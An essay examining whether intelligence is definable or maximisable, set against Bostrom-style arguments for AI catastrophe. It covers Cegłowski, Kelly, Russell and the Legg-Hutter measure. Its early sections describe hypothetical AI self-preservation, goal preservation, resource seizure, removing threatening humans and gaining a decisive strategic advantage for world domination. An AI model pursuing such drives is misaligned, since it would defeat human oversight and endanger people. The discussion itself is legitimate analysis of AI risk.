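# Can intelligence be defined or maximised? An objection to fears of AI catastrophe, and the replies

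## The argument for catastrophe and the objection to it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The worry usually concerns superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. People who take the risk seriously argue that such a system might arrive quickly, pursue goals unrelated to human welfare, and be too capable for anyone to stop. Some critics reply that nobody has defined "intelligence" well enough to show that it is a quantity a machine could keep gaining. They add that minds far above ours, if they are possible at all, might be idle or wretched and no danger to anyone. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made both points in a 2016 talk, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse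 a religion in disguise?* (2026) summed up his view as a denial that intelligence is "a single dial you can crank".

### From smarter machines to catastrophe

The argument for catastrophe starts with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1966). Good imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good did not mean this as a warning, and his paper opens by claiming that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early.

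Good's definition requires superiority in every intellectual activity, so superiority in machine design follows without any measure of intelligence. The next step is less secure, because a runaway process requires each generation to be better at design in particular, and by enough that the following gain comes at least as fast. "Intelligence" here means skill at building AI. Someone could accept all of this and still doubt that the final machine would be any good at diplomacy, for example.

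An intelligence explosion alone would not be a threat, since the machine might be friendly or indifferent. The argument for catastrophe also needs two theses about goals, both from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent's level of intelligence places almost no restriction, in principle, on its final goals, meaning the things it pursues for their own sake. Bostrom's examples include counting the grains of sand on Boracay and maximising the number of paperclips. He uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He admits a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long.

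This sense of "intelligence" is deliberately narrow. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, which is all the orthogonality thesis requires. The narrow sense makes the thesis easier to defend, but it also means that anyone who counts wisdom or moral insight as part of intelligence is using the word differently.

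Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek many of the same means. He lists five:

- self-preservation
- keeping one's final goals unchanged
- cognitive enhancement
- better technology
- more resources

A machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi will calculate more of them if it keeps running, keeps that goal, and has more hardware. In many situations it would also have reason to remove threats to itself, including people. Intelligence matters here because Bostrom expects more intelligent agents, other things equal, to be more likely to recognise these reasons. This step requires ranking agents by intelligence, but doesn't require a unit for measuring it.

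Bostrom qualifies his claim about cognitive enhancement, the item closest to Good's explosion, more than his critics tend to acknowledge. He notes that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for its own intelligence, and that thinking uses resources. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. He predicts a very strong interest in self-improvement in one special case, where an agent has fairly unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence.

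Views about the risk from superintelligence often depend on these two theses, as *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) notes. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined them with the intelligence explosion and a claim about power. Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) calls this claim the first mover thesis. It holds that the first superintelligence could gain a "decisive strategic advantage" from its head start, by which Bostrom means a technological lead large enough for complete world domination. Together, these claims describe a machine that has the power to do what it wants, no particular reason to care about humans, and some reason to take the resources we use. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs the conclusion as the claim that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion, and that such an explosion is a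 serious possibility.

The claim about power uses "intelligence" in yet another sense. In its summary of the book, *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would speed a machine's rise: intelligence amplification, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. The first is skill at building AI. The step from the explosion to world domination assumes that the other five come with the first, or that the machine can acquire them once it is good enough at redesigning itself.

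Bostrom also writes as if intelligence had a rate of change. Benthall gives his model as

dI/dt = O/R

where I is the system's intelligence, O the effort that goes into improving it ("optimization power") and R its resistance to improvement ("recalcitrance"). Suppose the system contributes to its own improvement in proportion to its intelligence while outside researchers contribute a steady amount, so that O = αI + β, and suppose R stays at a constant k. Then, from a starting level I₀,

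I(t) = (I₀ + β/α)·e^(αt/k) − β/α

which is exponential growth. Benthall, who rejects the conclusion of the book, points out that Bostrom never offers a definition of intelligence that one could quantify, nor units for any of the three variables. No other step leans so hard on the word. Here intelligence has to be a number, and the gaps between the numbers have to mean something.

### Cegłowski's talk

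Cegłowski gave *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016) as a talk at Web Camp Zagreb on 29 October 2016 and published the text on his site, Idle Words. He describes Bostrom's book as arguing that, given modest assumptions, an intelligence explosion is "both dangerous and inevitable", a much firmer claim than the one in Betz's version. He calls people who accept the case "alarmists". In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a catalogue of objections that builds partly on Cegłowski's list, Yampolskiy (2021) counts "alarmism" among the critics' terms of abuse, along with "technopanic" and "fearmongers".

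By Cegłowski's account, Bostrom's argument needs six premises:

1. Thinking minds exist, so they are possible.
2. The brain is ordinary matter, and in principle we could copy its structure and emulate it with electronics.
3. The space of possible minds is large, and no physical law caps intelligence at the human level.
4. Computers can still become smaller and faster by several orders of magnitude.
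5. An artificial mind would run at the speed of electronics and could redesign itself without relearning everything at a human pace.
6. Whatever its goals, an AI would want to improve itself, and would do so again and again.

This reconstruction is lopsided because all six premises concern whether a superhuman mind could arise and how fast. None of them implies that the machine would have bad goals or power over people, so catastrophe does not follow. Cegłowski supplies the missing claims in the stories he tells afterwards, explaining that alarmists think an AI's values would not resemble ours unless someone tuned them carefully. He discusses orthogonality only later, and rejects it because he thinks complex minds are likely to have complex motivations.

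In one of the stories, a robot that writes jokes spends a weekend recompiling itself, and by Monday it is tens of thousands of times funnier than any human who ever lived. It greets the researchers with a joke and they die laughing. The story is funny partly because nobody knows what it would mean for one joke to be ten thousand times as funny as another, and a listener may begin to wonder whether "ten thousand times as intelligent" has a clear meaning either.

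He states that doubt explicitly in his first objection, the "Argument From Wooly Definitions". The talk goes on to other objections and, in its second half, compares the fear of AI to a religion. The passage on definitions is only a few sentences long, but it makes four claims, some of which could be true even if others are false.

Cegłowski first objects that the meaning of "general intelligence" shifts. It can stand for human-like reasoning, skill at AI design, the ability to understand and model human behaviour, proficiency with language, or the ability to predict the future correctly. He is especially suspicious of the idea that intelligence resembles processor speed, so that any sufficiently smart entity could emulate a less intelligent one, however different their architectures. If the meaning changes between premises, the conclusion does not follow, but Cegłowski lists the senses without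 showing where a switch takes place. The philosophers Müller and Cannon tried to find one in 2021. According to Häggström's *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), they reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They take the claim about control to concern general intelligence, which covers every domain and so includes ethical reasoning, and the claim about goals to concern only the narrower, instrumental kind. Häggström answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. MIRI, a research institute that works on these risks, had already replied to the talk itself in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), arguing that the best arguments use vague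 terms without shifting their meaning.

Cegłowski next argues that people can define intelligence only by using themselves as the example, and so can't tell whether it is "a quantity that can be maximized". He doesn't claim that it can't be, but he thinks the burden of proof lies with those who write as if it can. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes an interview that raises a similar doubt, that intelligence may be a collection of task-specific heuristics with no "nice crisp formalization".

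The remaining two claims are guesses about what smarter minds would be like. Human-level intelligence could be a trade-off, so that more of it would mean less of something else. Cegłowski also suggests that an entity significantly smarter than a human being might be "crippled by existential despair" or spend its time in "Buddha-like contemplation". Four years earlier, Bostrom had listed contemplation and the renunciation of material acquisitiveness among the traits we cannot assume in a superintelligence merely because we associate them with wise people. His point doesn't rule out a contemplative machine, and Cegłowski claims only that one is possible. They disagree about how reassuring that possibility is.

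The guess about despair concerns entities "significantly smarter than a human being", and the guess about a trade-off supposes that intelligence comes in levels. If the complaint about definitions succeeds completely, it undermines both guesses. If "smarter" has no meaning, nobody can say that smarter minds would despair. The most charitable reading treats the passage as a series of fallbacks. Perhaps "smarter" doesn't refer to a quantity, but if it does, perhaps having more of it has drawbacks.

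Cegłowski's own third premise is harder to reconcile with the passage. He says that there is probably some natural limit on intelligence, but no a priori reason to think that we are anywhere near it. The smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as people, or sixty thousand times as smart, and he calls this an empirical question that we don't know how to answer. Yet "twice as smart" already assumes a scale with a zero and a unit, and without one the question has no answer. He may be speaking loosely, or stating Bostrom's view rather than his own. He gives the example of a traveller in pre-industrial times, who might have thought a cheetah was the fastest thing possible, until human beings built the motorcycle. The comparison works because speed can be measured in kilometres per hour. It also allows for a trade-off, since a motorcycle can outrun a cheetah but cannot feed itself.

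### Three ways to deny that intelligence is maximisable

Someone who denies that intelligence can be maximised might mean that no ranking of intelligence exists. If one program plays better chess and another translates better, there may be no fact about which is more intelligent. In mathematics, a ranking that can leave some pairs unranked is called a partial order, while a total order ranks every pair. Häggström, who defends the argument for catastrophe, adopts a partial order in a footnote, where he defines increasing an agent's intelligence as increasing it along one or more dimensions without decreasing it along any other. By this definition, a system that improves at chess and gets worse at translation has become neither more nor less intelligent. One can still search for systems that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another, but there may be many of them, each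 strong at something different, and no single one that is the most intelligent.

Intelligence may also have a ranking but no meaningful scale. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by which scratches which. It puts corundum at 9 and diamond at 10, but that does not mean diamond is a ninth harder. If intelligence is like this, "more intelligent" and "most intelligent" make sense, but "twice as smart" and the exponential curve do not. In the growth model above, we can relabel every system's score as J = ln(I + β/α). The new scores rank all systems exactly as the old ones did, but J rises linearly, by α/k per unit of time. The explosion becomes steady progress, although the same machines appear on the same dates and can do the same things. Showing that intelligence has no scale therefore undermines claims about the shape of the curve, but it does not answer people's fear of the machines themselves.

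The last possibility is that the scale is sound but ability cannot keep rising. Speed has well-defined units, yet nothing travels faster than light. In noughts and crosses, perfect play secures at least a draw, and no further cleverness improves on it. Neither limit comes from a faulty definition, and a quantity with a ceiling is, if anything, easier to maximise than one without. The fear of AI would be weaker if the ceiling were not far above the human level, or if the drawbacks of greater ability grew so steeply that further gains were not worthwhile. Cegłowski's trade-off and his despairing machine are both arguments of this kind, but his third premise counts against him on where the ceiling lies.

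The sections below examine these readings separately because evidence for one is not evidence for another. They start with whether many different abilities can be ranked on a single scale.

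## Whether many abilities can be ranked on one scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, rejected the idea of a single scale in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his site The Technium. "Intelligence is not a single dimension," he wrote, "so 'smarter than humans' is a meaningless concept." Kelly thinks that people who fear superintelligence imagine intelligence as something like loudness in decibels, with a small animal at the quiet end, a genius further up, and a machine's "roar" somewhere beyond. In his view, each mind combines many kinds of thinking, such as deduction, spatial logic and long-term memory, and minds differ in the mix as well as the amount.

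Kelly's main evidence comes from animals. On a single scale, an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla would each have a definite place, and he says we have no scientific evidence of such an order. He also says, without giving a source, that a squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years. Machines' abilities are just as uneven, since a calculator beats us at arithmetic and can do nothing else. Kelly expects future AIs to exceed us in many dimensions, but predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better".

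The lack of a ranking of animals by intelligence is weaker evidence than Kelly suggests, because it may only mean that nobody has devised a good enough test. He partly admits this, and ends the essay by conceding that someone might discover a universal metric. His prediction is also hard to reconcile with his slogan. To predict that no single machine will do everything better than we do, he has to understand what that would involve, and a machine that did it would be smarter than humans in a clear sense.

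The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence defines intelligence as the use of information to take decisions that save energy in pursuit of a given task. On this definition, nobody can say which of two systems is more intelligent until the task is specified. In *The Atomic Human and Africa's Digital Future* (2025), a talk at the University of Ibadan, he applied the same thought to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with roughly human breadth and level of ability. He called AGI "artificial general nonsense" and compared it to an "artificial general vehicle", since no vehicle is best for every journey. For example, he often brings his folding Brompton bicycle to talks because it is so flexible, but it is not much use for getting to the USA.

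The comparison is an argument against a best possible vehicle, but some vehicles can still be better than others. A van with four good tyres is better on any journey than the same van with a flat tyre. AGI, as most people use the term, doesn't have to be optimal at anything. Google DeepMind, for example, describes it as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Lawrence opens his talk with the story that Henry Ford's customers wanted a faster horse. Ford's cars were not optimal for every journey, but they were better than a horse for a great many.

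### Three systems and three tasks

A small example shows which comparisons survive when abilities differ. Suppose three AI systems take the same three tests, each marked out of 100.

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 70 | 66.7 | 72.5 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 65 | 68.3 | 66.25 |
| C | 95 | 85 | 75 | 85 | 87.5 |

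One system dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. C dominates both A and B, but neither A nor B dominates the other, so dominance gives only a partial order.

To rank A against B we have to decide how much each task counts. The usual method is a weighted average: multiply each score by a weight, where the weights add up to 1, and sum the results. A's lead over B is then

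30w₁ − 40w₂ + 5w₃

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights on the three tasks. With equal weights the lead is negative and B wins. If the first task counts for half and the others for a quarter each, A wins. C's lead over A is 5w₁ + 45w₂ + 5w₃, and its lead over B is 35w₁ + 5w₂ + 10w₃. Both are positive whatever positive weights we choose, so people who disagree completely about what matters will still agree that C is ahead.

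Equal weighting is not a neutral way to compare A and B, because the result depends on how the examiners divide up the tasks. Suppose they split task 1 into two tests, and each system gets its old score on both. With equal weights on the four tests, A averages 72.5 and B averages 66.25, which reverses their order although neither system has changed. The averages are the same as if task 1 had counted for half of the original score.

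The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make the same complaint about general intelligence. They imagine someone who sorts all cognitive tasks into types, weights each type, measures a system on every type and combines the results into one score. The formula could include a penalty for incompetence at anything important. This Model X might give a system an intelligence score of 3.56, but they argue that there will always be a Model Y, about as plausible, that gives a very different result. The Legg-Hutter measure, a formal score that weights every computable environment by its simplicity, is an attempt to avoid this arbitrariness.

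Their argument weakens comparisons like A against B much more than it weakens comparisons like C against A. Models X and Y may give C different scores, but both rank it first as long as each gives some credit for every task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept some rankings of this kind themselves. They say that chess machines and autonomous vehicles are narrower in their abilities than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

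A weighted average can also miss a good all-rounder. Suppose we replace C with a fourth system, D, which scores 71, 63 and 66. Neither A nor B dominates D, yet no choice of weights puts D first. Mixing 40% of A's scores with 60% of B's gives 72, 64 and 67, one point above D on every task, so A or B always has a higher weighted average than D. But if we judge each system by its worst result, D wins with 63, against 60 for B and 40 for A. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, describe the same effect in the rewards used to train AI agents. Some of the best available compromises between several objectives never come first under any linear weighting. Anyone who wants a single score must therefore decide whether to average at all before choosing weights.

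Dominance avoids these choices, but it becomes rare as the list of tasks grows. Suppose that two systems are equally likely to be ahead on any given task, that there are no ties, and that results on different tasks are independent. The chance that one system leads on all n tasks is then 2^(1−n), which is one in four for three tasks and one in 512 for ten. Real abilities are not independent, and the more strongly they are positively correlated, the more often one system will dominate another.

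### What "twice as smart" requires

Even a complete ranking would not tell us whether one system is twice as intelligent as another. That depends on what kind of scale the numbers belong to:

- On an ordinal scale, such as the Mohs scale, only the order means anything. We could replace the numbers with any others that keep the same order.
- On an interval scale the gaps mean something too, but the zero is a convention. The step from 10 °C to 20 °C is as big as the step from 20 °C to 30 °C, but 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50.
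- On a ratio scale, zero means that there is none of the quantity. Length and mass work like this. A plank that is twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet.

"Twice as smart" makes sense only on a ratio scale, where zero means none of the quantity. Kelly's picture of intelligence as loudness shows that a scale can rank things without meeting this condition. Decibels put sounds in a single order, but zero decibels is an agreed reference level, not silence. Every ten decibels multiplies the power by ten, so a 60-decibel sound has a thousand times the power of a 30-decibel sound, not twice.

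Averaging test scores assumes more than the order on each test. Suppose we replace the second test with one that ranks A and B the same way but gives them 50 and 82 instead of 40 and 80. Under equal weights, A now averages 70 and B averages 69, so A has overtaken B. An average makes sense only if a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale, and few tests guarantee this. C's lead is safer because dominance depends only on the order on each task. As long as the new test still ranks C first, C beats both A and B on every task.

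Even a complete ranking cannot always be expressed as a single score. Suppose we rank systems on one task and use a second only to break ties. This puts all systems in order, except those that tie on both. But if scores can take any value in a continuous range, we cannot reproduce this order by giving each system a single number. Vamplew and colleagues use this "lexicographic" ordering as an example of a preference that a scalar reward cannot represent.

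Kelly is not always consistent on this point. He writes that AIs "are not getting twice as smart every 3 years, or even every 10 years." If intelligence has no single measure, that claim has no clear meaning either. The experts he consulted told him that they had no metrics for intelligence. He can fairly object that people who claim exponential growth have no evidence for it, but he can't also report that the true rate is slower. The inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that AI advances level by level, and that each new level takes exponentially more complexity. As with the relabelled growth curve, progress looks steady if we count levels and explosive if we count complexity.

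Lawrence's definition suggests a ratio scale, but only for one task at a time. If intelligence at planning delivery routes means the energy that good decisions save, we can measure it in joules, and "twice as intelligent" means saving twice as much energy. Adding up the joules over all tasks to measure intelligence in general would weight each task by the energy it can save, so a program that trimmed the fuel use of container ships would count as far more intelligent than one that proved theorems.

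### Russell's chimpanzees

The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered Kelly in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) quotes the passage as an example of how little respect Russell seems to have for such arguments. But Russell concedes that we cannot rank all humans strictly by intelligence in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), an article based on a chapter of the book. He also thinks it is "quite meaningless" to compare the intelligence of the Go program AlphaGo with that of Google's search engine.

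His first reply is that a machine could exceed human capabilities in all the relevant dimensions, which would make it smarter than a human even by Kelly's strict standards. This is dominance, and system C is an example. Princeton CITP's blog post *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* makes the same point with baseball. Playing centre field takes running, throwing, accurate hitting and more, but any major league centre fielder is far better at it than the post's author, because the professional is better at every one of those skills. A commenter objected that we know the component skills of centre field, and asked whether we understand intelligence as well. The worry is fair, because someone has to list the relevant dimensions before anyone can say that a machine beats us on all of them.

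Bostrom's definition of superintelligence has roughly this form. It requires superiority "in virtually all domains of interest", so it needs neither weights nor a total score. "Virtually" allows a few exceptions, and "of interest" leaves the list open. Kelly's slogan is therefore a weak objection to the definition. It is a stronger objection to other passages in Bostrom's book, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote as evidence that he thinks of intelligence as a line. In one of them, Bostrom says that the most advanced AI of the time was far below the human baseline "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". That can be true without a single correct metric, as long as all the reasonable ones agree. But he goes on to imagine a machine that reaches approximate parity with us, and at that point the metrics will probably disagree, because a machine that overtakes people on one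 task after another will pass the human level at different times on different metrics. The Princeton post predicts this gradual overtaking, which would mean that there is no particular day on which AI becomes as intelligent as we are.

Russell's second reply is meant to show that a machine could threaten humans without surpassing them in every ability. He says chimpanzees can probably hold more in short-term memory than we can, even in tests of human skills such as remembering a string of digits. He cites no study for this in the article, but his argument works if chimpanzees surpass us in any important mental ability. Since short-term memory is an important dimension of intelligence, Kelly's reasoning implies that humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, and that "smarter than a chimpanzee" is meaningless. Russell calls this "cold comfort to the chimpanzees", who survive only because we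 allow it.

The example shows that we ordinarily call one mind smarter than another even if it is worse at some things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chimpanzee scores 80 on memory and 10 on everything else, while a human scores 60 and 90. The chimpanzee comes out ahead only if memory counts for more than 80 per cent of the total. Someone could insist on that weighting, but it would be strange. A standard between full dominance and a single correct scale is to call one mind smarter than another if it comes out ahead on every reasonable weighting. The comparison of humans with chimpanzees would easily meet this standard, but that of A with B would not.

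Kelly could answer that human beings decide which weightings are reasonable, and that we naturally favour the things we are good at. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly point out that a dolphin might judge us by how well we communicate through echolocation. Russell's example partly meets this objection, because the chimpanzees' position does not depend on anyone's opinion of short-term memory. He is concerned with the abilities that let one species decide the fate of another. Weights chosen for a purpose like this are less arbitrary than weights for intelligence as such would be. Lawrence similarly demands that we name the task first.

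We know how things turned out for chimpanzees, though, so we can see in hindsight that better recall of digits was not going to save them. We have no such hindsight about a machine that is far ahead of us at some things and behind at others, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to stay like that. They think that people will probably keep some strengths for as long as our architecture differs from the machines', and that a system with superhuman skills and real gaps is much more likely than a superintelligence that beats us at virtually everything. The chimpanzee argument shows that such gaps need not make the system safe, but we can't learn from it which gaps would. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, warns that because of this unevenness, people who expect AI to become just like us before it becomes superhuman might be caught off guard.

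Russell's argument also doesn't establish how much smarter one species is than another. We can be sure that humans are smarter than chimpanzees without knowing whether we are twice or fifty times as smart, or whether either figure means anything. His reply therefore doesn't settle whether Cegłowski's "sixty thousand times" means anything.

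## Averaging over every possible task: the Legg-Hutter measure

In the last section, the ranking of A and B depended on which tasks the examiners chose and how much each counted. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a score meant to need neither choice. It covers every task that a computer program can describe and weights each by the length of the shortest such program. Legg and Hutter start from much the same complaint as Cegłowski, that "nobody really knows what intelligence is", but they treat it as a reason to write a definition.

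Legg and Hutter collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and looked for what these had in common. Marvin Minsky, for example, had defined intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems, and John McCarthy as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Legg and Hutter settled on the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their definition mentions neither people nor brains, although Cegłowski thought we could define intelligence only by pointing to ourselves. The definition also leaves out wisdom and moral insight, so it is close to Bostrom's narrow sense of "intelligence".

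### The formula

To turn the summary into a number, Legg and Hutter imagine an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess. The agent's only goal is to collect reward, but an environment can give reward for anything from winning a game to solving a puzzle, so this one goal can represent many others.

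The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the environments and the symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward. A program must be able to compute these probabilities, and the total reward can never exceed 1.
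- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed universal computer, the reference machine. Mathematicians call this Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment counts for 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one for about a millionth.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the score, which they call universal intelligence.

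The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same first four numbers and then 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. The score is supposed to reward agents for the same preference for simplicity.

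The measure ranks some simple agents in the order we would expect. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does badly because it is superb in one complicated environment and useless in nearly all the others. A basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards after each observation does better, and one that also remembers its previous move does better still. Looking ahead helps too. In one environment, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and get a larger one for sliding down. Climbing and sliding yields more than five times the reward of resting twice, but an agent that considers only the next reward will mostly stay at the bottom.

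Legg and Hutter admit that for more complicated agents it is usually hard to prove which has the higher score. They also wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for our own senses. If people wouldn't, a machine could beat the human score without being superhuman at anything people care about.

AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest score. It starts by treating each environment's weight as the probability that it is in that environment, and it revises these probabilities after every observation. At each step it considers every action it could take and every way the environment might respond, then takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No agent does better on average under these weights, although others can do better in particular environments. Intelligence defined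 this way therefore has a maximum, and we can write down the agent that attains it. No computer could run that agent, because no program can compute K for every environment.

### Changing the reference machine

K depends on the reference machine. Any universal computer can run programs written for any other if it first loads an interpreter, so switching machines changes K by at most a constant number of bits. Legg and Hutter expect this constant to be small for reasonable machines. But the weights are powers of two, so a difference of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

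Suppose there are only two environments, a and b. On machine 1, a has complexity 1 and b has complexity 3. On machine 2, these complexities are swapped. Agent X masters only a, agent Y masters only b, and agent Z is good at both.

| Agent | Reward in a | Reward in b | Score on machine 1 | Score on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Z | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |

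X is four times as intelligent as Y on machine 1, but the ratio is reversed on machine 2, even though the agents are the same. The definition doesn't specify which machine to use, so the choice between two computers recreates the problem of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's Model X and Model Y. Z scores higher than both specialists on either machine, so changing machines doesn't reverse every comparison. But on a third machine, where a has complexity 1 and b has complexity 10, Z would score only 0.451 and X would come first.

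Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machines were simple. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that changing the machine can bring AIXI arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score, and any computable agent arbitrarily close to the highest.

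The main tool in the proof is what they call a dogmatic prior. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent starts with, and AIXI gets its prior from the reference machine. The construction works for any behaviour that a program could produce. Take doing nothing:

1. Start with the ordinary mixture of all computable environments. Build a new environment that behaves exactly like this mixture for as long as the agent does nothing, but pays zero reward for ever once the agent does anything else. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell.
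2. Choose a reference machine on which the new environment is so simple that AIXI starts out nearly certain that it is there. Every other computable environment keeps some weight, so the prior still meets the formal requirements.
3. As long as AIXI does nothing, the new environment and the ordinary mixture produce the same observations. Nothing AIXI sees can count against the threat, so its probability never falls.
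4. AIXI will therefore act only if it expects almost no reward from doing nothing.

In the proof, the threatening environment gets a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture gets ε/2, where ε is a small number. If ε is 0.01, AIXI assigns a probability of about 99% to the threat being real. Even if disobedience earned the maximum reward of 1 whenever the threat was empty, its expected reward would be 0.01/1.01, slightly less than 0.01. AIXI obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obedience. Leike and Hutter give the example of an AIXI whose job is to predict a string of bits and whose dogma gets every third bit right. It would follow the dogma and predict fewer bits correctly than someone tossing a coin.

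This is how AIXI can score near the bottom of the scale. Some computable agent has almost the lowest possible score on the original machine, and an AIXI with the matching dogma will imitate it for long enough to score about the same. One can also keep the ordinary AIXI and test it on a machine that gives almost all the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other action leads to full reward for ever. AIXI then scores almost 0, and any agent that starts with a different action scores almost 1. Every computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on the machine that makes its own behaviour the dogma, because even AIXI can do little better there than copy it.

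Switching machines harms a predictor far less than an agent. A predictor that uses the same kind of weights makes a limited number of extra mistakes on a different machine before it learns from the data. But an agent's actions partly determine what data it gets. The dogmatic AIXI never tries the forbidden action, so it never finds out whether the threat was empty.

We can't avoid the problem by relying on dominance, the standard by which system C beat A and B whatever the weights. Leike and Hutter also prove that when the list includes every computable environment, no agent dominates any other. For any agent and any rival that might seem to dominate it, there is an environment that gives the agent full reward, and the rival none, from the moment they first act differently. So even an agent that does nothing outscores every such rival in some environment. C can dominate A only if we leave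 most possible tasks off the list, as Bostrom does when he restricts his definition of superintelligence to "domains of interest".

### Which machines count as reasonable

Choosing a sensible machine might solve this problem, but nobody has yet found a criterion that works. Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and hope that their results will guide the search for a natural one. The mathematician Markus Müller imagined universal computers simulating one another at random, with short interpreters more likely than long ones, and looked for the machines that would appear most often in the long run. He found that no stable long-run distribution exists.

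We could instead require that the machine and some standard computer each need only a short interpreter to run the other's programs. Leike and Hutter object that we would then have to choose the standard computer. Their figures suggest that the rule would also allow some dogmatic machines. When ε is 0.01, a dogmatic machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run programs for the ordinary machine, and halving ε adds one more bit. The interpreter in the other direction has to describe the dogma, but a dogma such as "do nothing" can be described briefly.

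We might do better to ask which comparisons hold on all reasonable machines. In the toy case, Z stays ahead of both specialists as long as the complexities of a and b differ by no more than three bits. An agent that earned 0.99 in both environments would stay ahead up to a difference of six bits. This supports the expectation that the choice of machine matters less for very capable agents. But the full list includes every computable environment, and no agent can do well in all of them, since some punish whatever it does first. The expectation is plausible for machines on which such environments take a long program to describe, but Legg and Hutter offer it as an expectation, not a theorem. Requiring a comparison to hold on all reasonable machines also leaves open what "reasonable" means, as it did with humans and chimpanzees.

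Legg and Hutter also defend the score as an ideal that practical tests can approximate, and compare it to the definition of a random sequence. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. The comparison is a good defence of definitions that we can't compute, but not of one that depends on the reference machine. Switching machines changes complexities by at most a constant, which never affects whether an infinite sequence counts as random but can affect which of two agents counts as more intelligent. Leike and Hutter allow that AIXI may still serve as a "gold standard" for AI, but conclude that it is a relative theory of intelligence.

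### Objections to the score itself

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, nobody could calculate the score exactly, because K is uncomputable. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating it by generating programs at random, using them as environments, and weighting the agent's results by the length of each program. Examiners could also work through the programs from the shortest upwards, but they would need to reset the agent each time so that it couldn't learn the order of the tests.

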